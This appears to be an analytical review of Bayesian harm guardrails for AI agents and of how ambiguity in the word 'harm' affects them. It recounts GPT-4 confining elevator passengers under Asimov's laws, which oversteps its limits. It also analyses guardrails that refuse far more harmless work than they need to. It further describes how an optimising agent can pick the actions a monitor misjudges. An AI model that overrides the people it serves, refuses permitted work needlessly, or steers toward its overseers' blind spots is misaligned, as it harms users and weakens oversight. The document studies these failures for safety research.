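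The benefit of training only partly carries over to new material. The model was not trained on AmbiQT, a set of 1,954 ambiguous database requests. It found every valid answer for 49.1% of them, compared with 38.2% for the prompted 235B model. Harm descriptions differ more from the training material than AmbiQT does, and nobody can check a reading of "serious harm" by running a query.

Finding more readings also meant listing more spurious ones. On Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the trained model found every valid answer for 61.0% of the 123 ambiguous questions, but only 40.7% of the answers it listed for the 932 unambiguous questions were correct, as judged by another language model. When the researchers stopped repeating the scarce ambiguous examples during training, the share of correct answers to unambiguous questions rose to 82.1%, but the model found every valid answer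 for only 15.5% of the ambiguous ones.

A guardrail's developer would face the same choice. For safety-critical uses, Saparina and Lapata prefer including extra readings to silently committing to one. That makes sense when a person picks the intended reading from the list, but it is less obvious when a program blocks an action because any reading on the list counts it as harmful.

Saparina and Lapata also had three people check each of 172 interpretations from the trained model. About nine in ten interpretations fitted the answers the model had paired with them. This is evidence that the model explains its answers properly, but not that anyone would have meant the interpretations it lists.

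*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) presents CircleClar, a method for removing spurious readings. In the paper's example, the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* has two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. CircleClar asks a model several times for all plausible answers. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it, such as one that names the 1967 film, and then answers that question afresh. CircleClar keeps the original answer only if the model reliably gives it again.

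Tang and colleagues scored each model only on readings it could answer when they were stated explicitly, so missing factual knowledge did not lower its score. When asked once for a list, GPT-5.5 returned exactly the right set of answers for 16.8% of 1,000 general-knowledge questions and 11.5% of 96 AMBROSIA requests. CircleClar raised these figures only to 19.9% and 12.5%. Errors in the reference answers probably explain part of the low scores, since the single request succeeded for 35% of 100 questions whose reference answers the researchers had curated by hand. CircleClar can only remove candidates, so it cannot recover readings that the model never proposed.

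These experiments compare answers, so two readings with the same answer count as one. This doesn't matter for a single action, because readings that give the same verdict lead to the same decision. But readings A and B give the same verdict on a letter that causes only distress and different verdicts on a ruinous loan, so a list of readings drawn up for the letter could leave out one that is needed for the loan. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that comparing answers can hide ambiguity, when different meanings share an answer, or exaggerate it, when equivalent interpretations receive different answers. Its best methods compared the interpretations directly, detected ambiguity better than answer-based methods, and used much less compute.

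A model might still be able to detect that a sentence is ambiguous even if it cannot list the readings. *Trick or Neat* (2025) tested this on AmbiEnt, a collection of ambiguous sentences from 2023, and on a new set with adversarial variations. Most models struggled, and some tended to answer "yes" whether or not the sentence was ambiguous. But linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, could reliably identify the ambiguous sentences, so the activations contained usable information about ambiguity that the models' answers did not reflect.

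Tang and colleagues cite a related finding by Su and Cardie that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked whether it is ambiguous, but otherwise just answer it. A guardrail should therefore explicitly ask the model whether the harm description is ambiguous.

### Putting numbers on the readings

A model's weights are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the readings to which it gives 30% are the intended ones. Testing this requires many ambiguous texts whose writers have explained what they meant, and testing low weights requires the most. Small differences between low weights can change the decision, since the weighted-maximum rule blocked the warning when C had a weight of 0.05 but allowed it at 0.02. Over 100 texts, readings that deserve 5% would be the intended ones about 5 times, give or take 2, and readings that deserve 2% about twice, give or take 1.4, which is too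 close to distinguish reliably. Over 1,000 texts, the counts would be about 50, give or take 7, and about 20, give or take 4, which is a clear difference.

The listing experiments do not provide such a test, and Tang and colleagues explicitly leave aside how likely each reading is relative to the others. The existing evidence is about several ways of getting the numbers.

The simplest way to get readings and weights from a language model is to ask for them. In *NRR-Phi* (2026), ChatGPT returns the readings of a sentence with a confidence for each. It splits "I saw her duck" evenly between the bird and the movement. For "I shot an elephant in my pajamas", it gives 0.7 to the speaker wearing the pajamas and 0.3 to the elephant being inside them. These are sample outputs, not a calibration test, but 0.3 is surely far too high if the speaker is describing a real event. If a guardrail gave an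 equally absurd reading of "harm" a weight of 0.3, even the averaging rule would block every action that was certain to be harmful under that reading.

A second way is to ask the same question many times and count the readings behind the answers. Saparina and Lapata tried this with Qwen3 4B, using an ordinary prompt that did not mention ambiguity. With ten samples per request, the model did not find every valid answer for any of the 131 ambiguous AMBROSIA requests, because it kept returning to the same interpretation. On Abg-CoQA, ten samples included every valid answer for 18.7% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 10.6% for a single sample.

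The usual sampling settings cause part of the problem by distorting a model's probabilities. Saparina and Lapata used the settings that the developers recommend, including a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8. The temperature setting raises each probability to the power of 1/0.7 and rescales the results, which favours the likelier words. Top-p then keeps the most probable words until their total probability reaches 80%, and discards the rest.

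Suppose the model chooses among readings A, B and C with a single word, and their probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The temperature setting changes these to about 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. The program keeps only the most probable readings needed to reach a total of 80%. A falls just short of that, so the program keeps A and B and discards C. The samples would then show A about 81% of the time, B about 19% and C never. A developer can avoid this by turning off both the temperature setting and the 80% cutoff, but the model may still favour one reading for other reasons.

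Developers could also use a general measure of the model's uncertainty as a warning sign, but it may miss ambiguous questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that such measures were lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the models answered incorrectly. The models often picked one interpretation and answered it with apparent confidence. Measures based on word probabilities and on agreement between samples both had this problem. Asking the model to state its confidence worked better for some models.

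When a model does show uncertainty, it helps to know whether the cause is the wording or the facts. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) had a second model examine a set of answers and attribute the uncertainty to an unclear question, missing knowledge or both. Clarifying the question greatly reduced uncertainty attributed to the wording but had little effect on uncertainty attributed to missing knowledge. An overseer could check a guardrail the same way, by adding "including marked distress" to the harm description and seeing how much the estimate changes. However, the second model can't detect ambiguity from the answers if the first model always picks the same reading.

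Another possible standard is the spread of human answers. Tang and colleagues describe earlier work by Tomov and others that represents ambiguity as a true distribution over answers. Matching that distribution helps predict what people will say, but it can give the wrong weights for a harm description. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say that a panic attack is serious harm, but only 5 think that the electricity company meant to include panic attacks. The 60 are expressing their own values. A model that matched the answers to the first question perfectly would give C a weight of 0.60 instead of 0.05. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking people what the company meant, although the replies would still be guesses.

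### Rules written for AI

The experiments that come closest to testing a harm description concern the written principles that companies use to train models. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) begins with a conversation in which GPT-4 operated an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown against a deadly virus, a couple insisted on going to the lobby, and GPT-4 locked them in the elevator. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it released them, reasoning that further confinement risked more harm than good. GPT-4 appealed to harm in both decisions but never gave anyone a list of the word's possible readings.

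For the main experiment, the researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. Five open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, judged whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of them.

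These figures reflect model error as well as ambiguity, because a single dissent among the five models counts as disagreement. If each model independently gave the wrong verdict in 13% of conversations, the five would fail to agree about half the time even under a perfectly clear rule. The study also doesn't establish how often people would disagree under the original rules, because its seven human annotators assessed only rewritten versions.

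He and colleagues also told the models to apply each rule narrowly or broadly, and compared the resulting verdicts with the models' ordinary ones. Overall, the ordinary verdicts of all five models were closer to the broad interpretation. But for a rule about avoiding "toxicity, racism, sexism, and other forms of harm", most models leaned towards the narrow one. The weights a developer took from a model's default behaviour would therefore depend on the model and the rule.

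The researchers then tried to reduce the disagreement by giving all five models the same interpretive instruction, chosen from 12 they had adapted from the principles judges use to interpret statutes. On the five most disputed rules, across 5,000 conversations, the models usually agreed with each other more when given such an instruction. This could make a guardrail more predictable, but the instruction works by favouring some readings in advance, and whoever wrote the harm description may have meant a different one.

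Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. Here a single model judged each conversation under all 12 instructions, and the researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the verdicts agree and 1 when they split evenly. Average entropy was 0.265 for a rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and 0.027 for a rewritten version that responses must not "promote or condone" them.

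The meaning did change substantially, although most of the seven annotators did not think so. A soup recipe clearly does not condone torture, but whether it opposes torture is debatable. Some of the original disagreement may therefore have been about whether the rule required anything of harmless conversations, rather than about what counts as cruelty. He et al. accept that greater consistency does not guarantee agreement with the rule-maker's intent, and note that courts can consult the documents legislatures leave behind, while AI constitutions have no such record. A company could give its guardrail better evidence by keeping the drafts and minutes from writing its harm description.

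### Tests of semantic coverage

The 2026 design relies on semantic coverage, the property that the predictor does not confidently exclude the intended reading. Bengio and colleagues propose four kinds of test for anyone who builds the system. Applied to the electricity company, they might look like this:

- Minimal pairs differ only in whether they state a fact or report a claim. "The warning caused her serious harm" and "Her doctor wrote that the warning caused her serious harm" should get different probabilities if the doctor's letter is on file but its accuracy is in doubt.
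- Paraphrases and translations should leave the probability unchanged.
- Entailments and contradictions should obey logic. Serious bodily injury is serious harm under all three readings, so the probability of serious harm must be at least as high as that of serious injury. The probabilities of serious harm and of no serious harm must add up to 1.
- Cross-domain tests use factual statements of a kind that appears in the training data mostly as claims. "The customer was distressed" is an example, because most records of distress consist of somebody saying so.

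In the translation test, a change in the predictor's answer could be a correct response to a change in meaning. A French translator of "serious harm", for example, has to choose between *blessure grave*, which means a serious injury, and *préjudice grave*, which can include financial loss and distress.

Passing all four tests would not establish semantic coverage, because a predictor that was certain of reading A could pass them all while giving readings B and C zero weight.

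None of the experiments above applies these tests to a harm description. The study by He and colleagues comes closest, but it compares verdicts with one another rather than with what an author meant. The predictor has not been built yet, and its designers do not plan to start from an existing language model. The experiments are therefore directly relevant to the short-term plan but only indirectly relevant to the 2026 design.

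Language models are still indirectly relevant, because Bengio and colleagues cite their abilities as support for semantic coverage. They argue that a predictor that approximates its target well would have comparable abilities. It might also avoid some of language models' weaknesses, since its training would penalise it for settling on one reading when the evidence leaves several open. They suggest fine-tuning an existing language model with the new training objective and comparing the results. This could show whether the objective keeps the model from settling on a single reading.

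Researchers could test a model directly by collecting harm descriptions from many writers, recording which reading each writer meant, and counting how often the model gives that reading a weight below some limit, such as 1%. If this never happened in 300 independent descriptions, the researchers could be 95% confident that it happens in fewer than 1% of descriptions of that kind. The writers would have to record their readings before seeing the model's list, because the list could suggest distinctions they had never considered. They would also need to be able to answer that they had no particular reading in mind.

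## Does the method protect against ambiguous wording?

Suppose the electricity company meant reading C, under which "serious harm" includes marked distress, and its agent proposes a letter that will very probably give a customer a panic attack. The guardrail does not know which reading the company meant. It will still block the letter if four premises are true:

1. C is among the readings the guardrail considers.
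2. C has enough weight to affect the decision.
3. The guardrail's estimate of the harm probability under C is about right.
4. The decision rule blocks an action whenever a reading with that much weight gives it a high harm probability.

### How the premises fit together

Let c be the threshold, and let e be the largest amount by which the guardrail underestimates the probability of harm. If the true harm probability under C is above c + e, the guardrail's estimate is above c. C is on the list with enough weight, so the rule then blocks the letter. With c = 0.2 and e = 0.05, the guardrail blocks every letter whose true harm probability under C is above 0.25. The same reasoning works if the company meant A or B, provided the premises hold for that reading too. This reasoning spells out the assumptions behind Bengio's 2024 argument for rejecting any action that a plausible hypothesis predicts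 will cause major harm.

Each premise is necessary. If C is not on the list, the guardrail assesses the letter only for the risk of injury and financial loss and ignores the risk of a panic attack. If C is on the list with a negligible weight, the decision is the same, although an overseer could notice C and ask about it. If C has plenty of weight but the guardrail has no information that the customer is prone to panic attacks, it underestimates the risk and allows the letter. If C has a weight of 0.05 and a correctly estimated harm probability of 0.90, the averaging rule still allows the letter.

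The weight needed therefore depends on the rule. The table below assumes that an action is certain to cause harm under the intended reading and that the threshold is 0.2, or a rise of 1 for the log-odds rule.

| Rule | Weight of the intended reading that guarantees a block |
|---|---|
| Averaging | More than 20% |
| Weighted-maximum | More than 16.7% |
| Candidate-set, α = 0.04 | At least 4% |
| Log-odds, baseline risk 0.001 | At least 0.17%, if the action leaves the risk under other readings unchanged |

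The figure for the weighted-maximum rule is surprisingly high, given that the rule is meant to be cautious. The rule selects the reading with the largest product of weight and harm probability, which may not be the intended one. Suppose the intended reading has a weight of 0.15 and a harm probability of 1, and another reading has a weight of 0.85 and a harm probability of 0.18. The products are 0.150 and 0.153, so the rule selects the other reading, estimates the risk at 0.18 and allows an action that is certain to cause harm in the intended sense.

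The argument covers only harmful actions. A guardrail that blocked everything would satisfy its conclusion.

### Missing and spurious readings

A guardrail can leave out a reading that deserves substantial weight, or include one that deserves almost none. Bengio worries mainly about missing hypotheses. Suppose the electricity company's guardrail includes the spurious reading that any letter mentioning money does serious harm. It may block ordinary payment reminders, but it can still block the letter that would cause a panic attack, because C is also on the list. If C is missing, the panic attack isn't harm under any reading on the list.

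Spurious readings are also easier to find. A spurious reading that the network gives a weight of 5% will appear about 50 times in 1,000 samples from the network. Developers can then compare it with the evidence and train the network to lower its weight. But if C deserves a weight of 5% and the network gives it 0.01%, the chance that C appears at least once in 1,000 samples is about 10%. If C doesn't appear, the samples look the same as those from a network that correctly gives C almost no weight.

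Finding C is harder than checking it. Once somebody proposes C, the developers can multiply its prior by its likelihood, do the same for A, and find that C should have a fourteenth of A's weight rather than the seven-thousandth the network gives it. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues compared the search problem to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The searcher can measure the height of any place they visit, but they can't be sure they have found every peak unless they go everywhere.

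Bengio suggests also sampling from a more exploratory model that proposes hypotheses to which the main network assigns low probability. If half of the 1,000 samples came from a generator that chose evenly among 100 kinds of harm, distress would appear about five times. He would also have the AI consider every theory that people have written down, so that it could miss only those that people had missed too. This second approach should work better for readings of "harm" than for theories of physics, because somebody at the company had the intended reading in mind, while perhaps nobody has thought of the correct physical theory. But the company's staff may never have written their reading down.

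Bengio also points out that if one network both proposes actions and rejects dangerous ones, both tasks lack the same hypotheses. Such a system could not deliberately exploit a danger that none of its hypotheses covered, but it could still distress customers by accident. And an agent trained separately from its guardrail may well have hypotheses that the guardrail lacks.

Spurious readings can also weaken the guardrail, because the weights must add up to one. The weighted-maximum rule blocked the original disconnection warning because C had the largest product, 0.045. Suppose the guardrail adds a spurious reading with a weight of 0.30, under which the warning has a harm probability of 0.15. The other weights shrink by 30%, so C's product falls to 0.0315, while the spurious reading's product is 0.045. The rule now selects the spurious reading, estimates the risk at 0.15 and allows the warning.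 Bengio's reasoning fits a rule that blocks an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts harm, provided that spurious readings do not push the intended one below the cut-off for plausibility.

### Concepts the system may lack

The intended reading might also be missing because the system has no way to express it. A network could predict customers' behaviour from internal quantities that track late payments, phone calls and email length, none of which corresponds to distress. No adjustment of the weights would then produce reading C. This is related to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI system to report what it has worked out internally instead of what a person would say.

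Bengio and colleagues replied in 2026 that their predictor uses natural language for latent variables as well as for observed data. Anyone can therefore ask it about distress in ordinary words, and it should be able to interpret statements it has never seen because they combine familiar words. The predictor also gets practice with such statements during training. When a customer's sister writes that the customer was distressed, the Explainer has to include "the customer was distressed" among the statements that might explain the letter. The predictor then has to give that statement a probability, which training adjusts according to how well the statement helps to explain the evidence. In his earlier post, Bengio also suggested training the AI to prefer hypotheses that it can translate into natural language and back with little loss.

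The reply shows that the system can state C, but the system may not understand it. If the predictor answers questions about "marked distress" by estimating the number of complaints, its harm estimates under C are wrong even though C is on the list. Having C on the list is still an improvement, because people can compare those estimates with cases they have judged themselves, whereas they cannot test a reading that the system cannot express. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved the problem of latent knowledge.

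### Can anyone know that the intended reading is on the list?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes a broader objection. It is a weak source, because the online forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with language models, but its argument still deserves an answer. The note points out that the harm bounds in the Oracle paper require the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior above zero. Confirming this would require checking that the guardrail's theories describe the world well enough to predict harm, which is the safety problem the bounds were meant to solve. The note therefore concludes that the guarantee and its main condition are circular.

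A developer can have good reason to believe that a list contains the intended reading without knowing which one it is. Suppose the developer identifies 20 kinds of harm and lists every combination of them, which gives about a million readings. If the company meant some combination of those 20 kinds, its reading is on the list. But each reading then starts with a prior of about one in a million, so the candidate-set rule would need an α below 0.00000005 to keep the chance of ever dropping the true reading to 5%.

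Bengio and colleagues take a similar approach on a larger scale. Their theories are causal models of any length, written in natural language, mathematics or computer code, so they expect to be able to express every known scientific model. They require each theory to have a positive prior. This approach also answers the objection in the note that the proofs work only for a countable set of theories, one whose members can be put in a numbered list. All finite texts can be listed this way, including every reading that people can write down. But a real network has limited capacity, so its approximation could leave out the true theory even if the mathematics includes it.

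The note also claims that the bounds offer no fallback if the true theory is absent. For independent data, the Oracle paper does contain a partial one, because the posterior then concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth. However, Bengio and colleagues measure closeness by how well a theory predicts the observed data, and a theory can do that well and still be wrong about harm. If C is missing and B is the closest remaining candidate, the rule may eventually give an estimate at least as high as B's, but for the disconnection warning B's harm probability is only 0.10, while C's is 0.90. The note is therefore right about the practical danger but overstates how completely the mathematics breaks down.

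The guardrail does not always need the exact reading, though. If C is missing but the list includes the stricter reading "any upset is serious harm" with enough weight, that reading can block the letter. It is a less reliable safeguard, because the Oracle paper limits the chance of dropping the true theory but not the chance of dropping other theories. Evidence about how people use the word "harm" could soon reduce the weight of a stricter but false reading.

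### Errors in the estimates

Even with C on the list, the guardrail's numbers can be wrong if the network does not match the exact Bayesian posterior, or if the data behind the posterior lack important information. If the company's files contain no record of the customer's panic attacks, even a perfect calculation will underestimate the risk. Bengio and colleagues state their 2026 safety argument relative to the posterior and do not establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

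Bengio and colleagues propose a safety margin for the network's own errors. If an estimate can be off by at most 0.05, the guardrail can block actions at 0.15 instead of 0.2. In their 2025 paper, they call the uncertainty from these errors "computational uncertainty", because more computation can reduce it even without more real-world data.

A fixed margin works less well for small probabilities, which matter when the intended reading has little weight. In the earlier example of an improbable reading, the action raised the average harm probability from 0.001 to about 0.011, and the log-odds by about 2.4. If the network estimates 0.002 instead of 0.011, the error is less than one percentage point, but the estimated rise in log-odds is only 0.7, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 allows the action.

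The formal argument for accuracy also allows for rare errors. Bengio and colleagues assume that large errors become rarer with training among the questions the guardrail faces in use. They acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident about some unusual questions. That might be acceptable if questions arrived at random, but a capable agent chooses its proposals and could pick ones the predictor gets wrong.

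### When proposals are selected for passing

Suppose the electricity company's agent drafts 10,000 letters and plans to send whichever one will bring in the most money. Under C, 1,000 of them would cause serious harm, and the guardrail catches 990 of these. If frightening letters bring in more money than the rest, the most profitable letter that passes is one of the 10 the guardrail missed. The agent then sends a harmful letter even though the guardrail caught 99% of them. This can happen just because the agent chooses the most profitable letter, even if it is not trying to deceive anyone.

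Bengio and colleagues discuss this kind of failure as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. They tell the probably invented story of a factory that had a quota for the number of nails, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When the quota changed to weight, the factory made large nails that were just as useless.

Considering several readings can help, as the story shows, because neither trick would have worked if the factory had needed to meet quotas for both number and weight. Similarly, a plan that would injure a customer can pass a strict enough rule only if the guardrail underestimates the harm under A, B and C. But a letter that causes only distress is acceptable under A and B, so underestimating the harm under C is enough to let it through. Considering several readings therefore protects most against harms that all of them cover,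 which are the harms the wording was clearest about. Even that protection is weaker than it seems, because one network produces all three estimates and a single factual mistake can lower them all.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) use a hypothetical guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to show how rare dangerous combinations of errors should be. The guardrail would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns with each of 100 users before the harmful event occurred. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ predictors would make all 10,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence. A single misreading of the harm description could cause all 10,000 errors, in which case they would be far from independent. An agent that searches for errors can also steer towards the questions where they occur,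 and the paper does not cover questions designed to exploit the predictor.

Bengio and colleagues suggested several defences in 2025. The guardrail should be at least as capable as the agent it checks. It could spend longer on difficult questions, and generate explanations and artificial cases to correct a weakness during an attack. It should also reject questions that assume an almost impossible scenario, because a small error can change the answer completely. Suppose a scenario has a probability of 0.00001, and the probability that it occurs and leads to harm is 0.000009. The risk of harm in that scenario is 90%, but underestimating the second probability by 0.000008 reduces the estimate to 10%. Bengio and colleagues expect that stronger guarantees would also require limits on how developers build the agent. These defences would make errors harder to exploit, but none of them shows how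 many errors remain.

The harm description has the same problem as the estimates, since an agent can search for harmful actions it does not cover. Bengio and colleagues concede this in their 2026 paper, writing that choosing a harmful event in a way that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They reply that the choice need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis.

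The reply works for the predictor. Training does not reward the predictor for avoiding the harmful event, so it has no incentive to look for gaps in the definition, whereas an agent trained to minimise "serious harm" might look for them. The definition does not become a goal for the predictor, though it has some effect on training, because the paper requires the training questions to include enough of the ones the guardrail will ask about harm.

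The reply is much weaker for an agent outside the predictor. Only the guardrail stops that agent from sending a harmful letter, so a flawed definition of "harm" could let the letter through even if the flaw affects nothing but the guardrail. Uncertainty over readings can help when some readings on the list miss a harm that others cover, but not when they all miss it.

### When the authors meant the wrong thing

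The method infers what the authors meant, so it can correct a writing mistake. Suppose the company writes "never disconnect a customer when the outdoor temperature is above 0°C" but means "below". Suppose also that the guardrail initially assigns a probability of 99.9% to "below" and 0.1% to "above", and that authors write the opposite of what they mean 1% of the time. After taking the rule into account, the guardrail still assigns "below" a probability of about 91%.

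Now suppose the company writes "below 0°C" and means exactly that, because it believes cold is dangerous only below freezing. An elderly customer can develop hypothermia in an unheated flat when it is 5°C outside, but the guardrail correctly identifies the intended rule and allows the disconnection. The rule is clearly worded but based on a mistaken belief, so more evidence about what the company meant would not protect the customer.

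Uncertainty about the meaning can protect people from such mistakes by accident. Suppose the company meant only bodily injury, but the guardrail gives C a weight of 0.05. The candidate-set rule with α = 0.04 then blocks the warning, which the company never meant to forbid, and spares the customer a panic attack. If the company's staff then explain that distress does not count, C's weight falls to about 0.003 and the guardrail allows the warning, so the customer loses that protection.

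A designer could instead have the guardrail infer what the people who wrote the rules would have meant if they had known all the relevant facts. That might correct the temperature rule, since the company would presumably change it after learning about hypothermia. It might not help with distress, because the company may know about the panic attacks and still not want to forbid the letters. It would also make the guardrail harder to correct, because even if the staff said plainly what they meant, the guardrail could conclude that they would have said something else with better information.

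### The argument that nobody can fully specify harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a complete specification of harm is impossible, not merely difficult. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy of harm, H(O), measures how uncertain it is whether a case is harmful before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information, I(O; I), measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's central theorem is that

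I(O; I) < H(O)

whenever harm is "external" to the specification, so some uncertainty always remains. In Young's example, people label 1,000 medical cases, and their disagreement gives an entropy of 0.8 bits. If an AI system's specification accounts for 0.4 bits, half of the uncertainty remains.

The proof is only a sketch. Its argument is that harm is external to the specification and so contains information the specification lacks, whereas a complete specification would lack nothing. But a specification can fully capture something external to it. For example, a bank's $500 transfer limit exists independently of any program, yet a programmer can reproduce it exactly. The theorem also fails if people agree about every case. The entropy, which Young proposes to estimate from human disagreement, would then be 0, and the theorem would require the mutual information to be negative, which is impossible.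 In general, mutual information cannot exceed entropy but can equal it, so a complete specification is possible.

Young also defines "semantic entropy", which measures how widely probability is spread over the possible meanings of a word. With weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 for A, B and C, it is about 1.08 bits. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment while semantic entropy is above zero. The supporting argument has a similar gap because it assumes that a specification can never remove all the initial uncertainty about harm. A guardrail also doesn't have to remove all uncertainty about meaning to prevent harm. If a letter is safe under A, B and C, it is safe whichever one the company meant, even though the entropy is still 1.08 bits.

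The examples are more convincing than the theorem. Young notes that the same chemotherapy can harm a dying patient and benefit one whom doctors hope to cure. A medical AI told to "minimise harm" may have to choose between treating one severely injured patient and five with moderate injuries. It would treat the one if the phrase means limiting the worst harm to any individual, and the five if it means limiting the total. Nobody could realistically settle every such case in advance, and caution would not resolve this one, because leaving all six untreated would be worse under both readings.

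Young concludes that researchers should build systems that can operate safely while their specifications remain uncertain. A Bayesian guardrail is an attempt to do that, so the argument mostly supports the reason for building one. The argument would weaken the case for the method if no finite reading could match the intended meaning, because every list of readings would then omit the intended one. Even so, the guardrail would need only a reading that classifies the proposed action correctly. To block a letter that will cause a panic attack, it needs a reading that counts panic attacks as serious harm, but that reading need not define harm completely.

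## Does the method refuse too much?

The electricity company has thousands of harmless letters to send and a few that might cause a panic attack. A long list of readings of "harm" and a rule that gives substantial weight to improbable ones help a guardrail catch the dangerous letters, but they also make it block more of the harmless ones.

### How caution adds up

Suppose a guardrail considers 30 readings of "serious harm", each covering a different kind of harm, and an action has an independent 2% chance of causing each kind. The company meant only one of these readings, so the risk it cares about is 2%. The any-reading rule calculates the probability of violating at least one of them:

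1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

At a threshold of 0.2, the guardrail blocks the action, and it would have done so with just 12 readings. Under the averaging and candidate-set rules, the estimated risk is 2%, so the action is allowed. The any-reading rule would also allow it if the readings were nested and the widest had a harm probability of 2%. The problem is therefore worst when the readings classify different outcomes as harmful, as happens when a developer asks a model for as many interpretations as possible.

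The candidate-set rule uses the highest of several estimates, which is often too high. Suppose the true harm probability is 0.10 under each of 30 readings, and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single estimate would exceed 0.2 about 2% of the time, but the highest of the 30 would exceed it about half the time. If the network makes the same error under every reading, the extra readings do not increase the chance of exceeding 0.2.

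The log-odds rule is strictest when the baseline risk is low, so a far-fetched reading of "harm" is more likely to block a routine payment reminder than a letter to someone already in serious trouble.

If harmful actions are rare, even a fairly accurate guardrail will block more harmless actions than harmful ones. Suppose 1 in 1,000 letters would cause serious harm in the intended sense, and the guardrail blocks 99% of these and 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 letters, it blocks 99 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so 98% of its refusals are needless.

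### Why more data may not help

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as the first open problem at the end of the Oracle paper. Some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful, and the paper gives no bound on how much this would hamper an agent. The guarantee for the candidate-set rule protects only the true theory and does not ensure that false ones ever drop out. Where customer data cannot distinguish between the readings, C could still have a weight of 0.05 after 10,000 letters, and a guardrail with α = 0.04 would still block the warning.

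A cautious guardrail can also cut off the evidence that would correct its factual mistakes. If it overestimates how often warnings cause panic attacks and blocks every warning, nobody finds out how customers would have reacted. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes the same problem in an agent that plans for the worst case and therefore avoids anything new. It also cites an experiment by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

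### When refusing does the harm

The 2026 design assumes that withholding an output is the conservative choice. Bengio and colleagues add that a guardrail controlling an agent's actions needs a conservative default to replace an action that looks too risky. Doing nothing will sometimes be a bad default.

Suppose a storm is about to cut the power to a street where one resident depends on an electric oxygen machine. The power company's agent proposes to phone her at three in the morning. The call has a 0.90 probability of badly frightening her, which is serious harm under reading C, and it leaves a 0.01 probability of bodily injury. If nobody calls, the probability of injury is 0.30, and injury is serious harm under all three readings. A guardrail using the candidate-set rule with α = 0.04 evaluates only the call, estimates its risk at 0.90 and blocks it.

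The log-odds rule allows the call, because the average probability of serious harm is about 0.05 with the call and 0.30 without it. But comparing the call with silence under each reading would not be enough to fix the candidate-set rule. C treats a fright and a lack of oxygen as equally serious, so silence still looks safer under C, with a harm probability of 0.30 compared with 0.90 for calling.

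The word "causes" in the harm description is also ambiguous. If the agent stays silent and the resident is injured, some people would say the agent caused the injury, and others would say the storm did. A guardrail that treats blocking as always safe in effect gives all the weight to the second interpretation, without any evidence that the company meant it.

### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio's papers include only one experiment on these decision rules, a simulation in the Oracle paper. Bengio and colleagues used a bandit, a slot machine with several arms, that explodes when it pays out too much.

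The machine has ten arms, and the agent can pull an arm up to 25 times in each episode. Each arm has some of ten possible features, chosen at random, and the agent can see which ones. A hidden list marks each feature as 0 or 1, and an arm's average reward is the number of its features marked 1. Actual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends.

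The researchers set the limit at the best arm's expected average reward, about 4.1. An arm with an average reward of 2 therefore explodes on about 2% of pulls, one with an average of 3 on about 13%, and one with an average of 4 on about 45%. The agent favours arms with a high expected reward, so its preferences conflict with safety, as a company's pursuit of profit might.

The theories are the 1,024 possible hidden lists. The agent starts by treating them as equally probable and updates their probabilities after each pull. Before each pull, a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated risk of explosion is above a threshold. If no arms remain, the episode ends. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at various thresholds:

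- an averaging guardrail;
- a weighted-maximum guardrail;
- a candidate-set guardrail, with various values of α;
- a "cheating" guardrail that knows the hidden list and so uses the true risk.

The cheating guardrail allowed almost no explosions at low thresholds, but many at a threshold of 0.1. Risk accumulates over an episode even when the limit on each pull is correct. If every pull had a 10% risk, 93% of full-length episodes would end in an explosion. The averaging guardrail allowed no explosions at low thresholds and many at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

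The candidate-set guardrail's results depended strongly on α. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an arm, and explosions were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 0.1 so many episodes ended early that reward began to fall. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so both explosions and rewards were low. Raising the threshold helped little, because the guardrail still tended to overestimate the risk. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The weighted-maximum guardrail was about as conservative as the candidate-set guardrail with a low α, although the experiment did not meet the conditions for its guarantee.

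A low α is so restrictive partly because all 1,024 lists are tied at first. The candidate-set rule keeps the first 1/α lists, so at α = 0.001 it keeps 1,000. These very probably include the list in which every feature adds to the reward. Under that list, an arm with five features has an average reward of 5 and explodes on 81% of pulls. The guardrail may therefore reject every arm before the agent has observed anything.

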